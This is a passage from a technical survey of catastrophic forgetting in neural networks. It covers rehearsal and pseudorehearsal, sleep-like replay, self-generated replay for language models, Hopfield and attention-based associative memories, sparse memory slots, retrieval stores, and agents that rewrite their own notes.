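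The effect also appears in small nonlinear networks. A network that learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7 forgot more when it replayed two old examples than when it replayed none, and replay helped only with four or more examples. Replay always reduced forgetting in a network that learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that telling the similar shapes 0 and 6 apart depends heavily on which examples the network sees again. In a test with rotated digits, replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about three percentage points, while replaying a single 5 made little difference on average and increased forgetting in many runs.

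The buffers in most experiments hold far more than four examples, so this probably isn't a common cause of failure. The risk is greater for a system that saves only one or two examples of each thing it learns, and such a system would have to choose them carefully.

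## Can a network rehearse what it knows without keeping the old data?

Replay needs old examples, which are often unavailable because the data are private, lost or were never published. But a network's weights still hold much of what it learned from the data, so it can generate its own practice material. Language models can write text resembling their training data, and on tests of general knowledge, replaying that text protects them about as well as replaying real text. Most image classifiers cannot produce images, and methods that reactivate them with noise recover only part of what the classifiers have forgotten. In both cases, rehearsal mainly protects whatever the network happens to produce.

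### Answers to random inputs

In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a method called pseudorehearsal. Before new training begins, a program feeds the network random inputs and records the outputs. It then mixes these input-output pairs, called pseudo-items, into the new training data as if they were stored examples.

This works because a network is a function from inputs to outputs, and forgetting is a change in that function. Each pseudo-item records the function's old output for one input. If new training shifts that output, rehearsing the pseudo-item produces an error that pushes the output back. With enough pseudo-items, the function stays roughly as it was except near the new items.

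The three-weight learner shows how much the success of rehearsal depends on where the random points fall. After learning item A, the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1, its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Learning item B, the input (0, 1, 1) with target 0, lowers its output for A from 1 to 0.75. Suppose that, before learning B, the program had tried the random input (0, 1, 0) and recorded the output, 0.5. Fitting B and this pseudo-item together would give weights of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the output for A would stay at 1 without any further training on A.

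Suppose instead that the random inputs had been (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with the old answers 0.5 and 0. The only weights that keep both answers and fit B are (0.5, 0, 0), so the answer to A falls to 0.5, which is worse than with no rehearsal. Three pseudo-items with linearly independent inputs would determine all three weights, and the learner could not learn B at all. A large nonlinear network has more freedom to change its answers in one region and keep them elsewhere, but its pseudo-items still need to fall near the inputs that matter. Random pixels almost never look like a handwritten digit, so for images most pseudo-items preserve the network's answers to inputs that nobody uses.

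Robins argued in 1996 that catastrophic forgetting was a real problem in the evolution of the mammalian brain, and that consolidation during sleep solves it in a way functionally equivalent to pseudorehearsal. In *The consolidation of learning during sleep* (1999), Robins and McCallum suggested that any brain-like learning system that has to keep learning significantly new things will need a sleep-like mechanism. They worked with Hopfield-type networks, in which the units are connected to one another and settle from any starting state into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Many attractors are stored memories, so a random start often retrieves one.

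Robins and McCallum compared two uses for these retrieved patterns. In pseudorehearsal, the network relearns them while a second system, representing the hippocampus, supplies the new information. In "unlearning", the network first learns the new information and then weakens the patterns it retrieves, which is meant to remove unwanted associations that obscure the real memories. They judged that pseudorehearsal fits the evidence about sleep better. Their general claim about brain-like systems is a suggestion based on such comparisons, not a proof.

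### A second network to supply the inputs

In 2017 Hanul Shin and colleagues replaced the random inputs with realistic ones. In their method, generative replay, one network learns to produce images like those seen so far, and the old classifier labels them. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias report in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020) that generative replay prevents forgetting surprisingly efficiently on toy problems, even in class-incremental tests, but is hard to scale up.

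One reason is that the generator is itself a network learning tasks in sequence. It has to rehearse its own images to avoid forgetting how to make them, so flaws in one round's images become training data for the next. It also has to produce a wider range of images with every task.

### Replay driven by noise

A sleeping animal replays past activity without seeing the old examples again. Maxim Bazhenov's group at the University of California, San Diego, has tried to reproduce this in increasingly artificial networks.

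The most biological of these is a simulated patch of cortex connected to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020), in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, taught it a sequence in which five groups of ten neurons fired in order, from A to E. They then trained the same neurons on the reverse order. The longer this second training lasted, the worse the network became at completing the original sequence, and after 400 simulated seconds it did no better than before any training. But when the researchers stopped after 300 seconds and put the network into a state with slow waves of activity and no input, it improved at both sequences.

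Before sleep, many pairs of neurons had strong connections in both directions, one useful for each sequence. Sleep tended to strengthen one connection in a pair and weaken the other, and the number of working two-way pairs dropped to about 15% of what it had been. The two sequences then depended on largely different connections. Sleep could do this only while traces of the older sequence remained, because there was nothing left to replay once the reverse training had erased them.

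Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, tested a simpler network that steered an agent around a grid in search of food. Task 1 rewarded the agent for eating horizontal pairs of particles and punished it for eating pairs along one diagonal. Task 2 rewarded vertical pairs and punished pairs along the other diagonal. The score is the proportion of eaten particles that were rewarded, so random movement gives about 0.5. All the networks below had already learned Task 1, scoring 0.70 on it.

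| Further training | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 2 only | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Task 2 alternating with Task 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Task 2 alternating with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

During sleep, random pulses stimulated the network's middle layer, and connections changed according to when the neurons fired, with no rewards. This worked at least as well as going back to Task 1. The pulses matched each neuron's past firing rate, which could have passed on information about the old task. The researchers ruled this out by giving every neuron pulses at the same average rate, which worked about as well. Sleep also didn't teach the network a new task, since a network that had never trained on Task 2 stayed at chance on it, even when its sleep used firing rates from a network that had trained on it.

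Golden and colleagues also tried freezing the connections that mattered most for Task 1. Freezing 1% of them did not preserve the task, while freezing 10% preserved it but prevented the network from learning Task 2. With 5% frozen, the network did modestly on both. Sleep therefore let the network perform well on both tasks, which this simple form of protection could not do. But sleep interrupted training every 100 movements, before much damage had built up, and the experiment involved only two small tasks.

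### Sleep replay consolidation

In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to ordinary networks trained by backpropagation. Their algorithm, sleep replay consolidation, runs after the network finishes training on a new task.

It first changes how the units respond. In normal use, a unit's output rises smoothly with its input. During sleep, each unit adds up its input from step to step, fires when the total passes a threshold, and then resets to zero. The program also scales up the weights in each layer to keep the network active.

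It then feeds in noise. At each step, every pixel turns on or off at random, and pixels that were bright more often in past training are more likely to be on. The only old information the program has to store during learning is therefore the average of all earlier images.

After each step, the program adjusts the weights. If the units at both ends of a connection fired, the program raises the weight by a fixed amount. If only the receiving unit fired, it lowers the weight. If the receiving unit did not fire, the weight stays the same. This is a Hebbian rule, meaning that a connection changes according to the joint activity of the two units it links. The rule does not use a loss, a gradient or a correct answer. After many steps, the program removes the scaling, and the units behave normally again.

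Noise can reactivate old knowledge because a network's weights determine which units fire in response. When Tadros and colleagues fed a network completely random pixels, the units that had responded most to the learned digits fired more than a random selection of units.

A toy experiment shows what the weight changes do. A network with no hidden units learned two small black-and-white images and then two more. When the images overlapped enough, it classified all four as belonging to the second pair. Sleep restored the first pair by giving negative weights to the connections from pixels found only in the first pair to the output units for the second. The first pair's images then stopped activating the wrong output units. The weights to the first pair's own output units did not change, because those units never fired during sleep. In this case the algorithm is more like the unlearning that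 Robins and McCallum compared with pseudorehearsal than like pseudorehearsal itself.

The main tests are class-incremental. Each network learned ten categories, two at a time, and had to choose among all ten at the end. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
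| Elastic weight consolidation | 20.4% | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77.0% | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| Sleep | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| Replay of 0.75% of old data | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| The same replay, plus sleep | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| All categories at once | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% |

Sleep clearly beats elastic weight consolidation, but on digits it is 31 points behind a buffer holding about 45 small images of each digit. Orthogonal weight modification, a form of gradient projection, also does much better than sleep on digits and clothing. Sleep does better than both the buffer and orthogonal weight modification on the photographs, but it only had to repair the last few layers in that test, because the early layers came from a network pretrained on other photographs and stayed frozen.

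The evidence for sleep is stronger when it is added to replay, especially when the buffer is very small. The replay method iCaRL stores examples and classifies new images by their similarity to each category's average. Adding sleep raised its accuracy on digits from 53.4% to 70.0% when the buffer held 50 images, but made no difference when it held 2,000.

In a test on 200 bird species learned in two halves, sleep improved a network's accuracy on the first half, but a loss on the second half offset most of the gain. After ordinary training, the network scored 5% on the first half and 95% on the second. With sleep, it scored 63% and 45%. These scores are much better balanced, but the average rose only from 50% to 54%, while training on all the species together gave 82%.

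The method also depends on old data more than its storage needs suggest. Tadros and colleagues used an automated search to find the firing thresholds and scaling factors that gave the best performance on the training set. A system that had discarded its old data could not repeat that search and would have to use settings found elsewhere, which might not suit it.

### How long sleep can wait

In these tests the network slept after every task. People learn many things in a day before they sleep, so Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan (2026), in *Not Just After One*, trained networks on two to five pairs of categories in a row and applied sleep only once, at the end. Before sleeping, the networks had lost almost all their accuracy on the earlier pairs, but sleep restored a significant part of it.

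Average accuracy after sleep fell as the number of tasks increased. It fell gradually for digits and clothing, but for photographs it fell steeply from two tasks to three and then nearly levelled off. The most recent tasks did not always recover best. Bazhenov and colleagues suggest that recovery depends more on how much a task overlaps with the others than on how long ago the network learned it. Most weights shrank during sleep and only a few grew.

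A network can therefore retain much of what it learned even when its accuracy is near zero, as the early experiments on relearning also found. A sleep phase does not have to follow each task immediately, but waiting does some harm. The earlier simulations suggest that sleep can also come too late, since both González and colleagues and Golden and colleagues found that sufficiently long training on a competing task did damage that sleep could not repair.

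### Language models as their own source

A language model can produce realistic inputs without a second network. It learns to predict the next token of a text, so it can write new text that resembles its training data by choosing tokens according to its predictions.

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, explain why such text is suitable for replay. A model assigns a probability to every possible text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's:

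$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\log p_{\text{old}}(x) - \log p_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

The average is over texts $x$ written by the old model. The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so reducing the divergence means raising the probability that the new model gives to these texts, which is what ordinary next-token training on them does.

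Marek and colleagues compare this with a more precise version, which matches the old model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token it sampled. Suppose both models give "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. If the sampled token is "dog", ordinary training raises the probability of "dog", although nothing needs correcting. These changes cancel out over many samples but add noise in a small batch. Matching all the probabilities causes no change when the models agree. However, it requires a frozen copy of the old model to process the replayed text too.

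In the four-task arithmetic test described earlier, the problems the frozen copy generated for replay looked just like the original training data. Marek and colleagues then ran a more realistic test, training a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With standard fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the general text. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged, it learned less and forgot more. The model forgot less with replay than with either method, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model itself.

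In these small models, each sample began with a marker for the collection of text it was meant to imitate. Without the marker, the model would have had nothing to indicate which kind of text to start writing. The method therefore relied on the old material being labeled by collection, and a continuous stream of data might not come with such labels.

A model trained as an assistant raises another problem, since it learns to write answers but not the questions that prompt them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, only the marker that opens a text. The model produced what looked like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a piece about Cinderella and the beginning of a Python program.

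They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Because Meta has not published the original training data, they tested both the model's own samples and text collected for another model, OLMo 3, as substitutes. Training the model to match its old probabilities almost eliminated forgetting with either source. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text, which uses the text itself as the target, caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a second new body of text.

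This might also explain a surprising result from Bansal and Sanghavi. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, whose pretraining data are public, on mathematics problems, and found that replaying the model's own samples preserved its abilities better than replaying some of the real data, with ordinary next-token training in both cases. The model still predicts much of the real text badly, so training on that text changes it further, while training on its own samples produces no change on average.

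### When the model is full

Replay can influence what a network keeps, but it can't increase how much the network can store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that current language models can store two to four bits per weight. The heavily trained model that could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English had six million weights, so by these estimates it could store between 1.5 and 3 megabytes.

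To measure the effect, they tried to fine-tune different models to the same loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty for changing the old predictions, every model reached that loss but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it even after 100 passes through the data. Among models that had started with the same loss, larger ones forgot less. Replay still made a bigger difference than size over the range they tested, so a lack of spare capacity limits the method but isn't the usual reason models forget.

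Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting even without replay, but Marek and colleagues found that the gains shrank as the rate got smaller. Training also took proportionally longer, with about ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate. With replay, the models could use a high rate without the usual forgetting, and they reached the target in much less time. If a network has spare capacity, then, part of the benefit of rehearsal is speed, and training more slowly with smaller steps can give some of the same protection.

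Most of these experiments involved one new task and models with at most 46 million weights. Only the Llama test used a model with a billion weights.

### What the samples leave out

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that the choice of samples determines which abilities a model keeps. They fine-tuned three assistant models with roughly three to four billion weights on 9,600 questions and short answers about new facts, taken from either biomedical articles or engineering documents. They then tested the models on following instructions, mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge.

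Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores by an average of 28.1 percentage points across the five tests. Scores on the general-knowledge test, which only compares the probabilities of set answers, hardly changed. The losses came in the tests that require a written answer, because the models had learned to answer briefly. Their typical response to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter urging a friend to vote.

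Replaying text the models had written from only an opening marker reduced the average loss to 9.2 points. Replaying their own answers to 9,600 general instructions reduced it to 2.4. The models learned the new facts about equally well in all three cases. Both kinds of replay used the same penalty and number of tokens, so the difference came from what the models rehearsed. A model seldom writes like an assistant without an instruction to answer, and text written without one does little to protect that behaviour.

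The findings of Shi and colleagues limit what we can conclude from the earlier result. Marek and colleagues tested Llama only with multiple-choice tests of knowledge, which would probably have missed this kind of damage. But Shi and colleagues tested the unprompted samples under their own training settings, so they didn't directly test the method that Marek and colleagues used.

The better method is also less self-sufficient, because someone has to supply 9,600 instructions covering the abilities worth keeping. The instructions don't need to come with good answers. In a comparison that used ordinary next-token training throughout, the models lost 3.1 points when they replayed their own answers and 7.5 when they replayed the answers supplied with the instructions.

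Rare facts are harder to cover. If a fact comes up in one sample out of a million, a set of 100,000 samples has about a 90% chance of missing it. Matching all the probabilities helps a little by also protecting likely words that the model didn't choose, but only at points that the samples reach. The fact may still survive if it relies on weights that other samples protect or that the new training leaves alone. The method doesn't guarantee this, and average scores on broad tests would not reveal the loss of a few thousand obscure facts.

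Poor samples cause a related problem. A self-generated example can't correct the network's mistakes as a stored one can, because its answer comes from the network itself. If the three-weight learner's answer to A has already slipped from 1 to 0.9, rehearsing a pseudo-item recorded at that point will preserve the 0.9 instead of restoring the 1.

Over many rounds these errors can accumulate. If each round preserved 98% of what the previous model could do, and the losses were different each time, about two-thirds of the original ability would remain after 20 rounds. Rare facts may fare worse, because a fact that weakens in one round is less likely to appear in the samples for the next. The arithmetic test ran for only four tasks, with material simple enough for the model to reproduce perfectly, so it gives little idea of how fast errors would accumulate in a large model. Keeping the samples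 from the first round would stop the errors from compounding, but the learner would then be storing an archive again, this time of samples it generated itself.

Developers who have some of the original data can combine it with text generated by the original model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model whose post-training data are public. The developers mixed the new material with a portion of the original data and with answers and reasoning generated by the unmodified model.

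## Can a separate store of associations do the work instead?

A system can preserve old knowledge by keeping its weights fixed and storing new material in an associative memory, which returns an item when given a related or partial cue. This works well for separate facts, because adding a record need not change the existing ones. But similar records still interfere with each other during retrieval, and language models that keep rewriting their own notes often make those notes worse.

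### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

The classic associative memory is a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. A memory is a pattern of these values. To store P patterns, the network sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

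where $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Each pattern makes the connection between two units more positive if they have the same value and more negative if they have opposite values. Storing a pattern takes a single step, with no loss or gradient.

To recall a pattern, a program sets the units to a cue, such as a damaged copy of the pattern. Each unit in turn adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. The weight between any two units is the same in both directions, which guarantees that the units eventually stop changing.

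For example, a network of eight units might store two patterns, (+ + + + − − − −) and (+ − + − + − + −). The cue is the first pattern with its first unit wrong, (− + + + − − − −). Unit 3 has the same value as unit 1 in both patterns, so the connection between them is positive. Units 6 and 8 have the opposite value to unit 1 in both, so their connections to it are negative. For the other four units, the contributions of the two patterns cancel, leaving no connection to unit 1. Units 3, 6 and 8 are correct in the cue, so they all push unit 1 towards +1. The other units keep their values, and the network recovers the first pattern.

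This gets harder as patterns accumulate, because they all share the same weights. When the state of a network of N units exactly matches one of P random patterns, each unit gets an input of about 1 in the right direction, plus noise from the other patterns with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{P/N}$. The noise flips about one unit in 1,300 at 0.1 patterns per unit, and about one in 280 at 0.138. Each flipped unit then adds to the noise at the others.

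In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that large networks can contain these errors only up to about 0.138 patterns per unit. Just below that limit, the network recalls each pattern with more than 98% of its units correct. Just above it, the errors spread until the network settles in a state that doesn't closely resemble any stored pattern. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 random patterns, and adding a few dozen more destroys nearly all of them, including the newest. McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network, by contrast, kept the latest lesson and lost the earlier one.

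A network can avoid the collapse by letting old patterns decay. Marc Mézard, Jean-Pierre Nadal and Gérard Toulouse analysed networks of this kind in 1986. If a network of 1,000 units shrinks all its weights by about 1% before storing each new pattern, it can always recall roughly the last 50. It can keep learning indefinitely, but it permanently loses older patterns and holds only about a third as many as the original network does at its best.

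In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a different remedy, the "unlearning" that Robins and McCallum later compared with pseudorehearsal. Unlearning weakens false memories, which are stable states that nobody stored. For example, giving each unit the majority value from three stored patterns often produces one. Each time the network settles from a random start into some state $s$, the program subtracts a small multiple of $s_i s_j$ from the weight between each pair of units $i$ and $j$. Repeating this also makes the real memories more equally easy to reach, although too many repetitions would erase them too. Unlearning resembles consolidation because it is a separate step after storage that makes the stored patterns easier to recover. An associative memory can therefore benefit from consolidation if its items share weights.

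### Attention as a key–value store

Language models contain an associative memory that avoids this sharing. Most of them are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token in the input, the model computes two vectors, a key that other tokens can match and a value that holds the information to pass on. The current token produces a query $q$. Leaving out a scaling constant, attention returns

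$$\sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

which is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Suppose the right key scores 4 and two others score 1. The right value then makes up 91% of the result. If a thousand others score 1, it makes up only 2%, although its own record hasn't changed. Tripling all the scores would bring it back to 89%, so a memory like this can tolerate many competitors if it separates good matches from poor ones sharply enough.

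Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that this calculation is the same as one step of recall in a Hopfield network with continuous values and a different energy function. They also proved that the number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, provided the patterns are far enough apart. It can hold so many because it keeps each pattern separately instead of adding them all into one table of weights, but this means the store grows with every item.

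### Learning a pair without changing a weight

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, studied how language models form new associations in their input. They repeated a pair of tokens many times, then gave the first token alone and checked whether the model predicted the second. They tested six models, each with roughly 1 to 9 billion weights, and changed no weights during the test.

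Accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off at between 90% and 100%. It stayed there in four of the models, but began to fall after 40 repetitions in Llama2-7b and after 3,000 in Mistral-7b, even though the text still fitted within each model's maximum input. The researchers suspect that the decline in Mistral-7b is related to its form of attention, in which each layer uses only a limited stretch of the preceding text. They aren't sure why accuracy fell in Llama2-7b.

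They call these phases encoding, consolidation and forgetting, but their "consolidation" phase is only a plateau in accuracy. No separate process made the association more durable, and the association would have disappeared with the input.

Kolling and colleagues also measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two tokens, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. They chose pairs with starting similarities from 0.1 to 0.95. While accuracy was rising, dissimilar pairs moved closer together. During the plateau, pairs that had started between 0.55 and 0.75 moved apart, those below about 0.5 still moved closer, and the most similar pairs hardly changed on average. This matches the "non-monotonic plasticity" hypothesis about human memory, in which moderately similar memories separate, while very similar and very different ones don't.

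Competition from what the model already knew also affected whether pairs separated. For each pair, the researchers measured this competition by estimating how similar the second token's representation was to those of a thousand other tokens that could have followed the first. The stronger the competition, the more the pair tended to separate, or the less it moved together. Even highly similar pairs separated when competition was moderate or strong, and they stayed where they were when it was weak. So part of the apparent stability of highly similar pairs came from averaging across different levels of competition. Because each input contained only one pair, these results don't show how well a model keeps one new association while it learns others.

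### Memory slots inside the weights

A memory layer works like attention, except that its keys and values are trained weights, so they remain after the input is gone. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a language model of 1.3 billion weights with a pool of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer finds the 32 keys that best match each of four queries and combines their values. Most slots are not used for any given answer, so changing a few should leave most of the model's behaviour intact.

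That wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers trained every slot that the new text used, the model still forgot, because some slots serve many purposes, such as predicting grammar. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, therefore updates only slots that are unusually specific to the new text. It scores them with TF–IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

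$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch of text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general web text (1,000 in this case), and $|B_i|$ is the number of those that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 5% of the current use but appears in 900 of the sample batches scores about 0.005. One that accounts for 2% but appears in ten sample batches scores 0.09, so it gets priority. The program updates the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

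In the main test, the model learned a thousand facts one after another from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and the method updated 500 slots per batch. The researchers measured forgetting on another question set, NaturalQuestions, using a score based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one. This score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. It also forgot much less with this method when it learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia.

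Some of the difference comes from the optimiser. The reported results use plain gradient descent for the sparse method and a version of Adam for full fine-tuning and LoRA. With Adam for all three, the sparse method still forgot least, though by a smaller margin. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also forgot less with plain gradient descent, but they learned less as well.

Counting how general text uses the slots resembles calculating importance in EWC, since both identify what new training should leave alone. But the background counts stay fixed during fine-tuning, so they protect only what the model knew at the start. New facts avoid overwriting one another only if they mostly use different slots. A typical fact involved between 100 and 500 slots out of a million, so a thousand facts leave plenty of room. The experiment doesn't show what happens as the slots fill up.

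In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of three layers in an existing model of half a billion weights with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they first had to retrain the new layers on general instructions. They also tried an alternative to TF–IDF for scoring slots, which compares a slot's share of current use with its share of background use. TF–IDF preserved old knowledge better while the model learned TriviaQA, but the new rule worked better on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. The best way to choose slots seems to depend on the material.

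### Looking things up outside the network

A system can also store its records outside the network. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate embedding model turns each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts a question into a vector the same way, finds the stored vectors that point in the most similar direction, and adds the corresponding texts to the language model's input. In *CMT*, Li, Sun and colleagues store compressed vectors instead of the texts. Their system combines the most relevant vectors and feeds the result into a language model whose weights stay frozen.

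Adding a record to such a store doesn't change the existing records, but it can push an old one out of the search results. If the system passes only the five closest matches to the language model, and five newer records fit the question slightly better, the model never receives the old record even though it is still intact.

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, measured how competing records affect retrieval. They stored 1,000 facts with dates spread over 30 simulated days, scored older records slightly lower, and tested whether a search still ranked the right record first. They then fitted accuracy to a power law, $t^{-b}$, where $t$ is the record's age. Without added competitors, $b$ was about 0.009, so accuracy at 30 days would be 97% of its one-day level. With 10,000 unrelated sentences in the store, $b$ rose to 0.460, so accuracy would fall to about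 a fifth of its one-day level. In people, $b$ is about 0.5.

Barman and colleagues conclude that competition causes the forgetting and that time alone does not. The claim about competition is convincing, but without some effect of age on the scores, old and new records would do equally well and there would be no forgetting curve. The match with people is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned their settings, the penalty for age already followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and repeated runs gave values of $b$ from 0.34 to 0.82.

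Other comparisons with people fit less well. In 3.7% of searches, the right record ranked near the top but not first, which the researchers treated as the equivalent of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The rate in people is about 1.5%. Retention of facts repeated at long intervals was 99%, compared with about 65% in people. The closest match was on lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", after which people often falsely remember "sleep". With a similarity threshold strict enough to reject all unrelated words, the system accepted 58% of these missing words, and people accept about 55%. This match depends on judging familiarity by similarity alone. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) ran a version of the test on an agent that reads written notes, and it never claimed to have seen the missing word.

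More dimensions can make vectors easier to tell apart. When Barman and colleagues reduced one embedding model's vectors to 64 dimensions, adding 40,000 sentences from the same articles as the targets raised $b$ to 0.161. With 128 dimensions, $b$ never exceeded 0.020, and with 256 or more it stayed below 0.004. They argue that real systems remain vulnerable because embedding models concentrate most of their variation in about 16 dimensions, whatever their nominal size. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model that was nearly immune at full size has about the same effective dimensionality as a smaller one whose retrieval collapsed with 20 competitors per target.

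They also tried to reduce competition by merging nearby vectors into their average. In a test on 100 image categories, merging shrank the store by 62.5% but roughly quadrupled the loss on earlier categories, from 0.10 to 0.39. Averaging removes the small differences that distinguish similar records.

Keeping every record can do harm when facts change, because the system may retrieve the outdated version. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after facts changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. A useful store therefore needs a way to replace or mark old records, which reintroduces the risk of losing records that are still correct.

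### Agents that reorganise their notes

Agents are language models that carry out long tasks over many steps, and they often keep notes as text. Several systems now reorganise these notes while the agent is idle. An early version, *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), had a model study the background material before any question arrived and rewrite it with useful inferences added. On two sets of mathematics problems, models then needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was larger when the question was easy to predict from the background. These tests measured how much computation reasoning took, not how well anything survived later learning. As *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) points out, the method uses computation to process the context and doesn't train the model.

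In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called dreaming, which reviews an agent's past sessions on a schedule, looks for patterns and reorganises its memory (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes dreaming as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on the feature, one agent playing Pokémon Red had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept falling off the same ledge. Dreaming checked the note against the record of the session and corrected it, and the agent then got past the area. In another case, agents writing to the same file overwrote one another's entries and kept only 41 of 57 facts. Dreaming rewrote the instructions for organising the memory, and the agents then kept all 57.

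Anthropic's agents also turned about 350,000 company files into a wiki of 222 linked pages. Search combined with the wiki met 61% of the grading criteria, compared with 53% for search alone. However, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary, notes that this comparison used only 25 questions, and that a wiki did not clearly help with a task where finding one document was usually enough.

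Dreaming writes its results to a new store and leaves the old one intact. This matters because a rewrite can lose information that isn't stored anywhere else. In an example from *MemAgent* (2025), an agent had to find the headquarters of a company where a particular man had worked. It found the first clue, but its memory was full of irrelevant notes, so the clue was cut off. A later summary made room for the second clue, but the first was already gone, and the agent answered wrongly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports a similar failure, "context collapse", in which a model that rewrites all its notes at every step suddenly reduces them to a short, much less useful summary.

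### Does repeated rewriting preserve what was stored?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then went through them one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the puzzles using those lessons. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after repeating the process 50 times.

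The researchers also changed what the model could do when it updated its notes. The figures below are accuracies after 400 updates.

| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, without editing any | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no notes | 76.6% |

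Banning edits to existing notes added only 6.8 percentage points, while also hiding the earlier notes added another 20. This suggests that the influence of flawed early notes on later ones was a larger problem than editing notes in place, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most damaging step. Even the best form of note-taking did worse than keeping the original records.

The notes failed because the model combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or wrote lessons that fitted only the exact puzzles it had seen. The researchers distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, because the tasks stayed the same throughout and the knowledge became distorted instead of fading. Four recent, more capable models that managed their own notes also all improved at first and then declined, and after 400 steps only Claude Sonnet 5 still did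 better than it had with no memory.

Zou got a much better result with rewriting. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it updated its notes, which could hold only a fraction of what it had read. At the end it correctly answered 76% of questions about details from the conversations. An agent that kept as much of the latest conversation as would fit answered 14%. Recall was no worse for facts ten nights old than for recent ones, so ten rounds of updating did not gradually erase them.

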